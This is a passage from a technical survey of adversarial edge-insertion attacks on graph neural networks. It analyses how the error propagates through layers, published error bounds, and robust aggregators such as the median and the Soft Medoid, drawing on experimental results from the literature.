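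The theorem describes a small change in features on a fixed graph, so on its own it covers only carried error. An inserted edge also changes the walk. In the linear mean network of the example, the value at v after L layers is the average feature at the end of an L-step walk from v. In the clean graph the walk stays in v's triangle, but in the attacked graph it can cross to the other triangle, where the feature is lower by 5. The shift at v is therefore −5 times the probability of ending there. This probability is 1/4 after one step, 1/4 after two and 7/24 after three, so the shifts are −1.25, −1.25 and −1.46.

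The shift does not grow in layer 2 because, after one step, the walker is equally likely to be at v or at u, so crossings in the two directions balance. After two steps, the walker is more likely to be at v than at u, because it can return to v from a and b. A crossing from v to u is then more likely than one from u to v.

Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025), in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, prove a similar result for linear networks with sum aggregation. In these networks, y's share of x's sensitivity after k layers is the fraction of all walks of length k from x that end at y. In the example, the fraction that end in the other triangle is 1/4 after one layer, 2/7 after two and 1/3 after three.

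*Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and More* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica, 2025) points out that every walk delivers a separate message, so one node can contribute many times. One inserted edge therefore adds more than one message. In the example, v has 27 three-step walks before the attack and 48 after it.

### Hubs

When each node takes the mean over itself and its neighbours, an inserted edge changes a hub very little because the hub averages over so many nodes. But the hub passes that small error to many neighbours. Suppose a hub has 98 neighbours, each with four links, and the attacker connects it to a new neighbour with vector x. If the hub's mean was m before the insertion, it shifts by (x − m)/100 in layer 1. In layer 2, each of the 98 original neighbours shifts by a fifth of that, or (x − m)/500, for a total of about 0.2(x − m). If the attacker instead chooses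 a node with the same mean but only four such neighbours, each neighbour shifts by (x − m)/30, for a total of about 0.13(x − m). The hub spreads more distortion in total, but each of its neighbours shifts about 17 times less.

An attacker who wants to change one particular node's predicted class should avoid routing the change through a hub. Hubs are more useful for disturbing many predictions slightly, which may not be enough to change the predicted classes.

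Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, found a gap of this kind in attacks on node features. They estimate a node's total effect on the others by summing the probabilities that an L-step random walk from each node ends there. This score resembles PageRank, a standard measure of a node's importance. Their attacker cannot alter the highest-degree nodes, which represent celebrity accounts, so it alters the highest-scoring nodes among the rest.

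As Ma and colleagues made the feature changes larger, the model's loss kept rising, but the share of misclassified nodes levelled off. They attribute this to diminishing returns, because when one altered node is enough to flip a prediction, altering others that affect the same prediction adds to the loss without causing another error. They improved the attack by choosing nodes one at a time and accounting for this overlap. Since they changed no edges, their results concern only how error spreads once it is in the network.

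### Distant nodes

An inserted edge can affect the target only if it is close enough for its error to reach the target within the network's layers. With mean aggregation, an edge whose nearer end is r hops away first affects the target in layer r + 1. In a two-layer network, therefore, only edges that touch the target or one of its neighbours can affect it.

The error also shrinks with each hop it travels. If every node has four neighbours and only one shortest path leads to the target, an inserted edge at the target shifts it by (x − m)/6 in layer 1. An inserted edge at a neighbour shifts the target by (x − m)/30 in layer 2, and one two hops away shifts it by (x − m)/150 in layer 3. The last two shifts would be larger if several short paths connected the same nodes.

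How quickly influence spreads depends on the part of the graph. Xu and colleagues contrast the dense core of a social network with its sparse, tree-like outskirts. A random walk that starts in a well-connected core becomes almost equally likely to be at any node there after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the core's size. Each node then has a small, nearly equal influence on every other, so one more edge within the core should make little difference to a deep network. On the outskirts, influence stays local for longer. In one of their Google Plus examples, a walk that began on the outskirts covered few nodes until it reached the core after five steps, then spread rapidly. An edge inserted between its starting point and the core would let it reach the core in one step.

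Distance also limits poisoning attacks. To distort what the model learns, the attacker has to affect the embeddings of the labelled training nodes, and a two-layer GCN computes each of these embeddings only from nodes within two hops. *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) examined where Metattack, the gradient-based poisoning attack, places its changes. When the attack had altered 20% of the edges in the whole graph, it had made more changes inside the training set than there were original edges there.

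## Whether the distortion grows with depth

With an inserted edge, each layer adds new error to the error carried forward from earlier layers. The total error does not necessarily grow with depth, because averaging can shrink the carried error and some contributions can cancel. In the six-node example with mean layers, the shift at v approaches −2.5 after many layers, as all six nodes converge to −1.5. Nodes a and b change class in layer 5.

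The example exaggerates the effect of depth, because no path joined the two triangles before the attack, so their clean values could never mix. In a connected graph, many rounds of averaging also pull the clean embeddings of different classes together, so a deep network may misclassify nodes even without an attack.

### A bound for L layers

A recursion gives an upper bound on the error. In it, the size of the embeddings is the square root of the sum of their squared entries, and the size of a matrix such as Â, E or W is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The recursion holds if the activation function σ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never enlarges a difference, and maps 0 to 0. ReLU has both properties.

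Let e_l be the size of the error after layer l, and let λ be at least as large as the norms of both Â and Â + E. Splitting the error into carried and fresh parts gives

e_l ≤ ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ · ( λ e_{l−1} + ‖E‖ ‖H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖ ), with e_0 = 0.

The fresh part depends on the size of the clean embeddings. Because σ maps 0 to 0, each layer can enlarge them by at most the factor λ‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖, so

‖H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖ ≤ λ^(l−1) · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾‖ · ‖X‖.

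The fresh error of layer l then passes through the remaining L − l layers, each of which can enlarge it by the same kind of factor. Whichever layer it starts in, it contributes at most λ^(L−1) ‖E‖ ∏‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ ‖X‖ to the final error. Adding the L contributions gives

e_L ≤ L · λ^(L−1) · ‖E‖ · ∏‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ · ‖X‖.

The normalised operator of a GCN has norm 1 before and after any attack, so λ = 1 and the bound is L · ‖E‖ · ∏‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ · ‖X‖. Kenlay and colleagues prove this case by induction over the layers.

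Mean aggregation can have a spectral norm above 1, but the same argument works if we measure the size of the embeddings by the length of the longest vector at any node. In the corresponding matrix norm, mean aggregation has norm exactly 1 and E has norm 2/(n + 1), where n is the smaller of the two input counts at the ends of the inserted edge before the attack. With weight norms of 1 and n = 5, each layer adds at most a third of the length of the longest feature vector to the error at any node.

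### Linear and exponential growth

The table gives the bound as a multiple of ‖E‖ · ‖X‖ when every weight matrix has the same norm w.

| Layers | λ = 1, w = 0.5 | λ = 1, w = 1 | λ = 1, w = 2 | λ = 3, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 64 | 108 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 8 | 2,048 | 17,496 |

The bound grows linearly with depth if λw = 1 and exponentially if λw > 1. If λw < 1, the bound eventually shrinks, but so do the clean embeddings, so a small error may still change the predicted class.

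Even the linear growth cannot continue indefinitely. In a GCN, the clean and attacked embeddings each have norm at most ∏‖W⁽ˡ⁾‖ · ‖X‖, so they differ by at most twice that. The linear bound is tighter than this limit only while L · ‖E‖ is below 2.

Much of the exponential growth under a sum is a matter of scale, since the clean embeddings grow too. But an inserted edge can also raise the norm of the sum operator. In the six-node example the norm rises from 3 to 3.41, so in a deep network the size of the attacked embeddings relative to the clean ones grows exponentially, by about 14% per layer.

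### The bound compared with the actual error

The next table compares the bound with the actual error in the example for linear layers with weights of 1. Each error value combines the errors at all six nodes.

| Layers | GCN, actual error | GCN, bound | Sum, actual error | Sum, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 16.1 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7.4 | 67.5 | 249.7 |

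The GCN's actual error approaches 6.1 as layers are added, while the bound on that error rises by about 2.5 with each layer. From the sixth layer on, the bound exceeds the simple limit of 14.3.

One reason for the gap is that a GCN preserves the full size of an error only if the error extends smoothly across a connected part of the graph. Suppose every node has four neighbours and only one node has an error. The next layer gives a fifth of that error to each of five nodes, which reduces its overall size by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Averaging over clean neighbours therefore damps an isolated error, but it gives little protection if the attacker has pushed most of a node's neighbours in the same direction, because the average of similar errors is about as large as each one.

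The bound is also loose because ‖E‖ does not depend on features or classes. A harmless new neighbour whose embedding equals the mean of the existing inputs gives the same bound as the most harmful node of equal degree.

The norm of a change to the graph also doesn't measure how many edges were inserted. In the unnormalised adjacency matrix, inserting one edge is a change of norm 1, and so is inserting a thousand edges that share no nodes. A bound based on this norm has to hold for the most damaging of all attacks with the same norm. A small bound therefore guarantees stability, but an attack may do no damage even when the bound is large.

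### Published bounds

Kenlay and colleagues relate ‖E‖ to node degrees for a change they call double edge rewiring, in which the attacker deletes two edges and joins their four endpoints in new pairs. Every node keeps its degree. If R_u is the number of rewirings that involve node u, d_u its degree, and δ_u the smallest degree among the neighbours it loses or gains, then

‖E‖ ≤ max_u 2R_u / √((d_u + 1)(δ_u + 1)).

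This limit is 0.4 for one rewiring among nodes with four neighbours each, and 0.02 if they have 99 neighbours each. Kenlay and colleagues conclude that GCNs are stable to rewiring between high-degree nodes, especially if the changes are spread across the graph, but they suspect that their bounds are loose in practice.

Inserting an edge also changes degrees, so their formula does not cover it directly, but adding up the changes in each row of the GCN's operator gives a similar result. If both ends of the inserted edge and all their neighbours have four edges each, ‖E‖ is at most 0.27, and if they all have 99, it is at most 0.015. The guarantee is weakest at low-degree nodes, which attackers prefer. Kenlay and colleagues point out that ‖E‖ is at least as large as the largest single change in the operator, so it cannot be small when an inserted edge joins two low-degree nodes.

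Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, limit the probability that an attack moves the output of a GCN by more than a threshold s. Their Theorem 4.2 covers changes to the graph's structure. If P is the product of the weight norms and ε the budget, the limit is

P · ‖X‖ · ε · (1 + L·P) / s.

The theorem's bound is also linear in L when P is fixed, but it contains the weight norms twice. With two layers of norm 2, its factor P(1 + L·P) is 36, while the recursion's factor L·P is 8. The two results are not directly interchangeable, because ε measures the change in the adjacency matrix before normalisation. The theorem bounds a probability, so it gives no information once the bound exceeds 1.

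Another of their theorems gives a bound for feature attacks on the sum-based network GIN. The bound stays above zero even when the attacker's budget is zero, so it does not measure damage.

Hadou, Kanatsoulis and Ribeiro (2022), in *Space-Time Graph Neural Networks with Stochastic Graph Perturbations*, derive an error bound that grows exponentially with depth and infer that deep networks are less robust. They study networks for signals that change over time, on graphs that lose edges at random. For ReLU, the bound is proportional to L · Fᴸ, where L is the number of layers and F is the number of features per layer. This has the same form as the recursion, with F in place of each weight norm. The analysis allows for all F features in a layer to reinforce one another, so the exponential growth reflects a pessimistic assumption about the weights. Their experiments use single-layer networks and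 so do not test how the error grows with depth.

A recent analysis shows linear and exponential growth as two cases of one formula. In *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Liang, Yi and colleagues ask how well robustness on training graphs carries over to new graphs. Part of the answer is a limit on how strongly the output responds to small changes in the weights. They study networks that add the original features again in every layer. With l layers, the limit is proportional to

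1 + τ + τ² + … + τ^(l−2),

where τ is the largest weight norm if the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz. For five layers the sum is 4 if τ = 1 and 15 if τ = 2.

The formula only partly resembles the recursion, because it describes changes in the weights, not in the edges. Liang and colleagues let the attacker replace the whole adjacency matrix, so their result is the same for one inserted edge as for a completely different graph. They acknowledge that it does not distinguish between patterns of edge changes and leave a finer analysis to future work.

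### Experiments with deeper networks

In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of depth by comparing GCNs with two, three and four layers. They used Metattack to change 5% of the edges, retrained each network on the altered graph, and averaged its accuracy over ten runs.

On Cora, with 10% of the nodes as training data at every depth, accuracy under attack rose from two layers to three and fell with four. Wu and colleagues conclude that depth and robustness have no straightforward relation. They suggest that deeper networks need more training data, so in a second experiment they increased the training data along with the depth. Accuracy under attack then improved with depth on all four graphs (Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and Amazon Photo, a network of 7,650 products whose edges link products bought together).

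These results contradict the idea that every added layer makes a network more fragile. They are weaker evidence that depth itself protects a network, because the second experiment changed two things at once. Wu and colleagues also found that more training data improved accuracy on Cora when the depth stayed the same. They measured accuracy after the attack, which depends on both a network's robustness and how well it classifies the clean graph.

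Wu and colleagues also computed attacks on a GCN of one depth and applied them to a GCN of another. Attacks computed on a shallower network reduced a deeper network's accuracy more than attacks computed on the deeper network itself. This suggests that the attacks computed on the deeper networks were not as strong as they could have been. The deeper GCNs' accuracy under those attacks therefore overstates their worst-case robustness.

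The experiments also do not test the recursion, because the recursion keeps the weights fixed and Metattack, as a poisoning attack, affects them. A direct test would train networks of several depths on the clean graph, then insert the same edges into the graph for every network and compare the errors with the gaps between the class scores.

### Weight norms and initialisation

Large weights enlarge the carried and the fresh error alike, and their norms multiply from layer to layer. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, trace these norms back to the random values that the weights have before training. Their bound for structural attacks has the same form as Theorem 4.2, but replaces the norm of each weight matrix with

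2ᵗ ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W*‖,

where W₀ is the initial matrix, W* is the solution that training approaches, and t is the number of passes over the training data. After 200 passes, 2ᵗ is about 10⁶⁰, so the bound has no practical value as a number. Ennadir and colleagues note that a small learning rate makes the dependence on t roughly linear. They use the bound to predict that large initial weights and long training make a network more vulnerable.

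They tested both predictions on two-layer GCNs, using Cora and Citeseer and attacks that changed between 10% and 40% of the edges. When they drew the initial weights from a normal distribution, a larger variance made the attacks more successful. When the attacks changed 30% or 40% of the edges, the choice of variance made a difference of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scaling up two other kinds of initial weights had the same effect. During training, accuracy under attack first rose and then declined, while accuracy on the clean graph levelled off.

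However, a large weight norm is not harmful in itself. In an L-layer ReLU GCN without bias terms, multiplying every weight matrix by 10 multiplies both the error and every class score by 10ᴸ, so the rescaling changes no predicted class on either the clean or the attacked graph. Liang and colleagues use this property to rescale a GCN's layers without changing its predictions.

The effect of the attacker's distortion depends on how strongly the weights amplify it relative to the differences between classes. Large initial weights may increase this relative amplification if training on a few labelled nodes leaves much of their randomness in place, but the experiments do not isolate this cause.

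Abbahaddou and colleagues propose a GCN with weight matrices that are close to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix scales every direction equally, so it cannot amplify a distortion more than it amplifies the differences between classes. They designed this network mainly to resist attacks on features, and their results for those attacks do not show how well it resists inserted edges.

### Skip connections

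A skip connection passes a node's earlier vector directly to a later layer. APPNP, a network that first computes a prediction R⁽⁰⁾ from each node's own features, mixes that prediction back in at every step:

R⁽ᵏ⁾ = (1 − α) Â R⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + α R⁽⁰⁾.

If the attacker inserts edges after training, R⁽⁰⁾ stays clean, since it does not depend on the graph. Each step multiplies the carried error by at most 1 − α. The contributions of successive steps then form a geometric series, and for any number of steps the total error is at most

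((1 − α)/α) · ‖E‖ · ‖R⁽⁰⁾‖.

The factor (1 − α)/α is 9 for α = 0.1 and 1 for α = 0.5. The error still accumulates, but its limit no longer rises with depth. The drawback is that useful information from distant nodes also contributes less.

### Keeping a node's own vector separate

A related design gives a node's own vector a separate weight, so that it does not count as just one more neighbour. Zhu and colleagues analyse a layer of the form

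((1 − α) Ā + α I) X W,

where Ā takes the mean over the neighbours alone and α is the weight of the node's own vector. They compare two such layers with two ordinary mean layers, under the simplified assumptions of their earlier theorems.

By Theorem 3, any single edge change that raises the loss raises it strictly less in the network with separate weights, provided that linked nodes share a class more often than by chance and α > 1/(1 + d_u), where d_u is the degree of the node at the other end of the changed edge. This means α must exceed 0.2 if the new neighbour has four links and 0.5 if it has one. Many of the neighbours that attackers choose have only one link.

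The six-node example shows how this differs from a skip connection. With α = 0.5, v has the value 0.17 after one layer and keeps its class. The second layer uses v's already distorted vector, and v falls to −0.11. This is better than the −0.25 of an ordinary mean, as the theorem predicts, but still in the wrong class. If the second layer instead uses v's original feature for the separate term, v has the value 0.31. With more layers of this kind, v settles at about 0.21, so it keeps its class at any depth.

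Zhu and colleagues tested two-layer networks with one or both of these features. GraphSAGE joins a node's own vector to the mean of its neighbours' vectors. H2GCN joins the embeddings from every layer to a transformed copy of the node's features. GPR-GNN takes a learned weighted sum of information from different distances, starting with the node itself. They used Nettack to make as many changes at each target as the target had neighbours, then trained the networks on the altered graph. The table shows each network's accuracy on the targets, alongside that of a network that ignores all edges.

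| Network | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 20.6% | 5.6% |
| GPR-GNN | 82.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% | 13.9% |
| GraphSAGE | 82.2% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| H2GCN | 82.8% | 38.9% | 27.2% | 44.4% |
| APPNP | 72.2% | 58.3% | 56.1% | 79.4% |
| No edges | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 86.1% |

APPNP was 40 percentage points more accurate than the GCN on Cora under attack, but about 11 points less accurate on the clean graph. GPR-GNN gained only about three points under attack, so a separate term for the node itself does not guarantee much protection. On all three graphs, the network without edges was the most accurate under attack. These designs probably get part of their advantage from relying less on the graph.

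The gains also depend on whether the attack comes before or after training. When Metattack changed 20% of Cora's edges before training, accuracy was 32.0% for the GCN and 62.6% for APPNP. When the changes came after training, most networks lost less than two points and the designs showed no clear advantage. Zhu and colleagues also certified the networks on Cora by randomised smoothing, with noise that only inserts edges. The average certified radius was 0.17 insertions for the GCN and 0.95 for APPNP, so the improvement is not specific to one attack algorithm.

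Wu and colleagues tested the same designs and, judging by accuracy under attack, rated APPNP as robust and GraphSAGE as highly vulnerable. But when Metattack changed 10% of Cora's edges, GraphSAGE lost 5.9 points from its clean accuracy, the GCN 9.0 and APPNP 10.2. On Amazon Photo, the losses were 16.3 points for GraphSAGE, 26.1 for the GCN and 11.9 for APPNP. GraphSAGE's low accuracy under attack on these graphs is therefore due in large part to its low accuracy before the attack, and APPNP resisted the changes better than the GCN on Amazon Photo but not on Cora.

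## Replacing the mean with a median, a trimmed mean or a Soft Medoid

If a GCN is fragile because outliers can shift its aggregator's output, replacing only the aggregator with one that resists outliers should make the network harder to attack. However, a reviewer of Geisler and colleagues' paper objected that a network's weights and activation functions may already compensate for outliers, in which case a new aggregator would add little.

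### Median, trimmed mean and medoid

The coordinate-wise median sorts the inputs' values in each coordinate and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of inputs is even. The trimmed mean also sorts each coordinate. With n inputs and a trimming share α, it discards the ⌊αn⌋ lowest and the ⌊αn⌋ highest values and averages the rest (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). The medoid works on whole vectors. It is the input with the smallest total distance to the others:

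medoid(X) = argmin_{y ∈ X} Σ_j ‖x_j − y‖.

In the six-node example, v has the inputs 1, 1, 1 and −4 after the attack. The median, the medoid and the trimmed mean with α = 0.25 return 1, while the mean returns −0.25.

The medoid is always one of the input vectors, but the coordinate-wise median can lie outside their convex hull. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is (1, 1, 1).

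The median and the medoid have a breakdown point of one half. For the trimmed mean, Chen and colleagues give (⌊αn⌋ + 1)/n, because the attacker needs one more outlier than the aggregator discards from each end. They set α to 0.45 in their experiments. At that setting, the trimmed mean can differ from the median only at nodes with more than ten inputs, because with ten or fewer it discards all but the middle one or two.

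As long as the genuine inputs form a majority, the median in each coordinate stays within their range. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), which studies machine learning across many computers when some send false updates, gives a bound on its error. If f of n inputs are bad, the median lies within

2(1 + f/(n − 2f))

times the spread of the genuine inputs from their mean, where the spread is the root-mean-square distance. For a Cora paper with five genuine inputs, the factor is 2.5 after one insertion, 3.3 after two, 5 after three and 10 after four. After five there is no bound. The median thus protects a node best when its genuine neighbours resemble one another.

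### The Soft Medoid

A median or medoid is awkward to train, because only the selected input receives a gradient. Geisler and colleagues therefore replaced the medoid's hard choice with a weighted average, the Soft Medoid:

t(X) = Σ_i s_i x_i, with s_i = exp(−D_i/T) / Σ_q exp(−D_q/T).

D_i is the total distance from input i to the others, and T is the temperature. A central input has a small D_i, so it gets a large weight. As T approaches 0, the weight concentrates on the most central input and the result approaches the medoid. As T approaches infinity, the weights become equal and the result approaches the mean.

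At node v in the example, each genuine input has a total distance of 5 and the outlier has 15, so the outlier's weight relative to a genuine input is exp(−10/T).

| Temperature | Weight of the outlier | Output at v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.45 |
| 50 | 21% | −0.07 |
| Infinite (the mean) | 25% | −0.25 |

The breakdown point is one half at every finite temperature, however close the Soft Medoid comes to the mean. The proof is easiest to follow if g genuine inputs all lie at zero and b bad inputs all lie at the same point, a distance p away. (Placing the bad inputs together is the attacker's best choice, since it keeps their total distances small and their weights high.) A bad input then has the total distance gp and a genuine one has bp, so

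weight of a bad input / weight of a genuine input = exp(−(g − b)p/T).

If g is larger than b, this ratio falls exponentially as the attacker moves the bad inputs away. Their pull on the output is their distance times their weight, and it shrinks to zero because the weight falls exponentially while the distance grows only linearly. A finite temperature changes only how quickly the weight falls. If g equals b, the ratio is always 1 and the output is p/2, which grows without bound as p increases.

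The full proof allows the genuine inputs to lie anywhere. It relies on a lemma that any approximation to the medoid, however loose, keeps the breakdown point of one half if its output grows more slowly than p.

Even so, v changes class in the example at any temperature T above about 35. A single outlier there can cause a shift of at most roughly 0.055 T, which is finite for each T but grows without limit as T increases.

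To use the Soft Medoid in a GCN, Geisler and colleagues multiply its weights by the GCN's own and rescale the result. The guarantee then requires the genuine inputs to hold more than half of the total GCN weight, however many inputs there are. An attacker can exploit this by choosing new neighbours with few links. The paper with two ordinary neighbours and a famous one has four inputs, so it would take four insertions to break an unweighted median. If each new neighbour had one link before the attack, three insertions are enough, because their combined GCN weight is 0.65 and that of the genuine inputs is 0.57.

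### Changing only the aggregator

The cleanest experiment is by Chen and colleagues, who trained two-layer GCNs with the usual weighted mean, with the median and with the trimmed mean. They then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test nodes with Nettack, using budgets of one to five edges and keeping the trained weights fixed. They summarise the results in one score,

Σ_{q=1}^{5} q · p_q,

where p_q is the accuracy on the targets after q changes. Larger budgets count for more, and a network that classified every target correctly at every budget would score 15.

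| Graph | Direct: GCN | Direct: trimmed mean | Direct: median | Indirect: GCN | Indirect: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 4.50 | 4.59 | 9.50 | 11.52 |
| Cora ML | 2.95 | 5.51 | 5.68 | 10.08 | 11.62 |
| Citeseer | 1.98 | 3.56 | 3.67 | 7.81 | 9.43 |
| Pubmed | 1.14 | 3.80 | 3.71 | 9.12 | 11.89 |

The median did better than the weighted mean in every comparison. Its accuracy on the clean graphs was about the same (87.0% against 86.6% on Cora), so its higher scores do not come from starting with a better classifier.

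This is good evidence that the aggregator contributes to the fragility, but it leaves much of the damage unexplained. At 87% accuracy, a network unaffected by the attack would score about 13. Under direct attack on Cora, the median kept about 35% of that score and the GCN kept 16%. Under indirect attack, the median lost about 1.5 points and the GCN lost 3.5.

The median in this experiment also ignores the GCN's degree weights, which give new neighbours with few links more influence. Nettack tends to pick such neighbours because it chooses its edges on a simplified GCN. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ignoring these weights rather than from resisting outliers. A comparison with an unweighted mean would have shown how much.

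A different defence supports the same explanation. Chen and colleagues also tested a GCN that keeps its weighted mean but first deletes edges between papers with no words in common. It scored 3.89 under direct attack on Cora, a gain nearly three-quarters as large as the median's, so many of the harmful neighbours were probably outliers. Under indirect attack on Pubmed, however, SimPGCN, a network that balances links against feature similarity, beat the median by 12.46 to 11.89. Indirect damage can therefore also be limited without an outlier-resistant aggregator.

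### Separating the aggregator from graph diffusion

Geisler and colleagues got their best results by combining the Soft Medoid with graph diffusion, which replaces each node's links with weighted links to a larger set of nearby nodes. The weights come from a random walk that returns to its starting node with probability 0.15 at each step, and each node keeps only its 64 largest weights. A node with four neighbours can then aggregate dozens of vectors.

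On Cora ML, the combination raised the average certified radius from 0.25 to 0.89 insertions, while clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 77.0%. Results for the other networks tested help separate the effects of the two changes.

| Network | Average certified insertions | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 82.3% |
| GCN with Soft Medoid, T = 50 | 0.25 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion, weighted mean | 0.25 | 83.5% |
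| Diffusion, coordinate-wise median | 0.41 | 80.1% |
| Diffusion, medoid | 0.73 | 72.4% |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 0.66 | 82.3% |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, T = 0.5 | 0.79 | 79.5% |
| Diffusion, Soft Medoid, T = 0.2 | 0.89 | 77.0% |

Diffusion alone did not improve the radius, but every resistant aggregator did when combined with diffusion. The table doesn't show how a strongly resistant aggregator performs without diffusion, because the only Soft Medoid tested that way had a temperature of 50, at which it may behave almost like a mean.

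The median and the medoid have the same breakdown point but very different radii, 0.41 and 0.73, so the breakdown point alone does not predict how much protection an aggregator gives. The medoid network is also the least accurate in the table, probably because the medoid discards all but one input. At T = 1, the Soft Medoid more than doubled the GCN's radius without reducing accuracy. Lower temperatures increased robustness but reduced accuracy down to about T = 0.2, below which robustness also declined.

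A radius of 0.89 means that about 89% of the correctly classified nodes are certified against one insertion. The share of all nodes that the smoothed classifier both classified correctly and could certify rose from 21% to 66%.

Results under attack were similar. When Geisler and colleagues changed 25% of the edges, using the gradients of an ordinary GCN to choose them, accuracy was 61.9% for the GCN, 62.4% with diffusion, and 71.9% with both diffusion and the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2. Under DICE, which changes edges mostly at random, the Soft Medoid was slightly less accurate than the GCN (77.7% against 78.5%) because its accuracy was lower before the attack.

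The Soft Medoid compares every pair of inputs at a node, which is slow for nodes with many neighbours. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, introduced a faster successor, the Soft Median, which weights each input by its distance from the coordinate-wise median. It too has a breakdown point of one half. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes the resulting defence as a GCN with two changes, diffusion and a new aggregator. On Cora ML, an unmodified GCN had an accuracy of 64.5% after PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack designed for large graphs, changed 10% of the edges. Adding diffusion raised this to 67.4%, and also using the Soft Median raised it to 75.2%.

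Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues also measured how far an attack moved the embeddings inside a network. The shift was only about 20% smaller with the Soft Median than with a GCN's weighted sum. Even this modest reduction can evidently keep many predictions correct, presumably those close to a decision boundary.

### Nodes with few neighbours

Since d + 1 insertions break the median at a node with d neighbours, low-degree nodes remain easy to attack.

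Chen and colleagues tested budgets of up to five edges, enough to break the median at any node with four neighbours or fewer. A node with three neighbours would score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 out of 15 if it kept its class for exactly as long as most of its inputs were genuine. The low degrees in citation networks may therefore explain much of the gap between the median's scores and the maximum.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, tested two defences that clean the graph before training, one by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes and the other by approximating the adjacency matrix with a simpler one. After Metattack added 25% of noisy links, both defences did worse on low-degree nodes than on well-connected ones. Low-degree nodes are harder to classify even without an attack, so outliers don't explain all of this gap. Their own method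 adds links from low-degree nodes to similar ones, which, like diffusion, gives the aggregator more inputs.

Geisler and colleagues chose diffusion for this reason. The Soft Medoid alone helped mainly at nodes of higher degree, but with diffusion it was up to eight times as robust as a GCN at low-degree nodes. Diffusion also makes bad inputs harder to count, because a random walk that crosses an inserted edge can continue to the new neighbour's own neighbours. One inserted edge may then add several outliers, although each has only a small weight.

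*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports that when attackers choose their edges using the defended model itself, the Soft Median still beats a GCN but fails badly as the attack budget grows relative to the target's degree.

The choice of target nodes also affects how robust a network appears. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) reran seven attacks and a range of defences in more than 453,000 experiments. It found that the usual selection, which goes back to Nettack, can underrepresent high-degree nodes and so exaggerate the attacks' success. Its own targets included the best-connected nodes that the model classified correctly. On Cora, the strongest attack that changed one edge after training flipped a carefully tuned GCN's predictions for 32% of these targets, whereas Chen and colleagues' exhaustive search flipped them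 for about 80% of all nodes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the attacks differ as well as the targets, but they show how much the older results depend on their setup. Geisler and colleagues used the original Nettack selection for their tests on single nodes, while Chen and colleagues drew their 1,000 targets at random.

### One layer and the whole network

Geisler and colleagues' theorem bounds the output of a single aggregation if its genuine inputs are finite and form a majority. In the second layer, the inputs are embeddings from the first, some of which the attack may already have distorted. A neighbour can then count as a bad input even though its edge to the target is genuine.

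Suppose v has four neighbours and a two-layer network aggregates with the median, with each node's own representation included among its inputs. If an attacker inserts k edges at v and breaks b of its neighbours in the first layer, v receives k + b bad inputs and 5 − b good ones in the second layer. The median breaks once k + b is at least 5 − b. Breaking a neighbour takes two insertions if its only link is to v, because it then has two inputs, and five insertions if it has four links.

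| Edges inserted at v | Neighbours broken | Total edges, if neighbours have one link | Total edges, if neighbours have four links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 15 |

In the third row, the attacker supplies only one of v's six first-layer inputs, far below half, so the first-layer guarantee at v holds. The network's output at v still breaks because two distorted neighbours join the inserted one in the second layer. A guarantee for the network would require a limit on insertions at v's neighbours as well as at v.

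The spread from neighbour to neighbour doesn't reduce the number of edges the attacker needs in this example, since every route takes at least five. With a mean, one edge is enough, either at v or at one of its neighbours. Under the median, indirect attacks need especially many edges when the neighbours are well connected, which fits the smaller losses that Chen and colleagues found under indirect attack.

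These counts are for outliers of unlimited size. With ordinary features, an attacker may need fewer edges, because a shift that stays within the genuine range at each neighbour can still change the median at v.

A network can avoid the problem by aggregating only once. PPRGo, which was designed for very large graphs, first computes a vector from each node's own features and then combines these vectors in a single step, with weights from the same kind of random walk as diffusion. Inserted edges cannot distort the vectors before that step, so the final output is bounded as long as most of the weight in that step is genuine. In the test with 10% of the edges changed, PPRGo with a Soft Median was 77.0% accurate on Cora ML, compared with 70.0% for ordinary PPRGo. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues ran the same combination on a graph of 111 million papers, where the Soft Median reduced the attacker's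 success rate from about 90% to 30% for budgets of a quarter of each target's degree.

### Later results and the expectile

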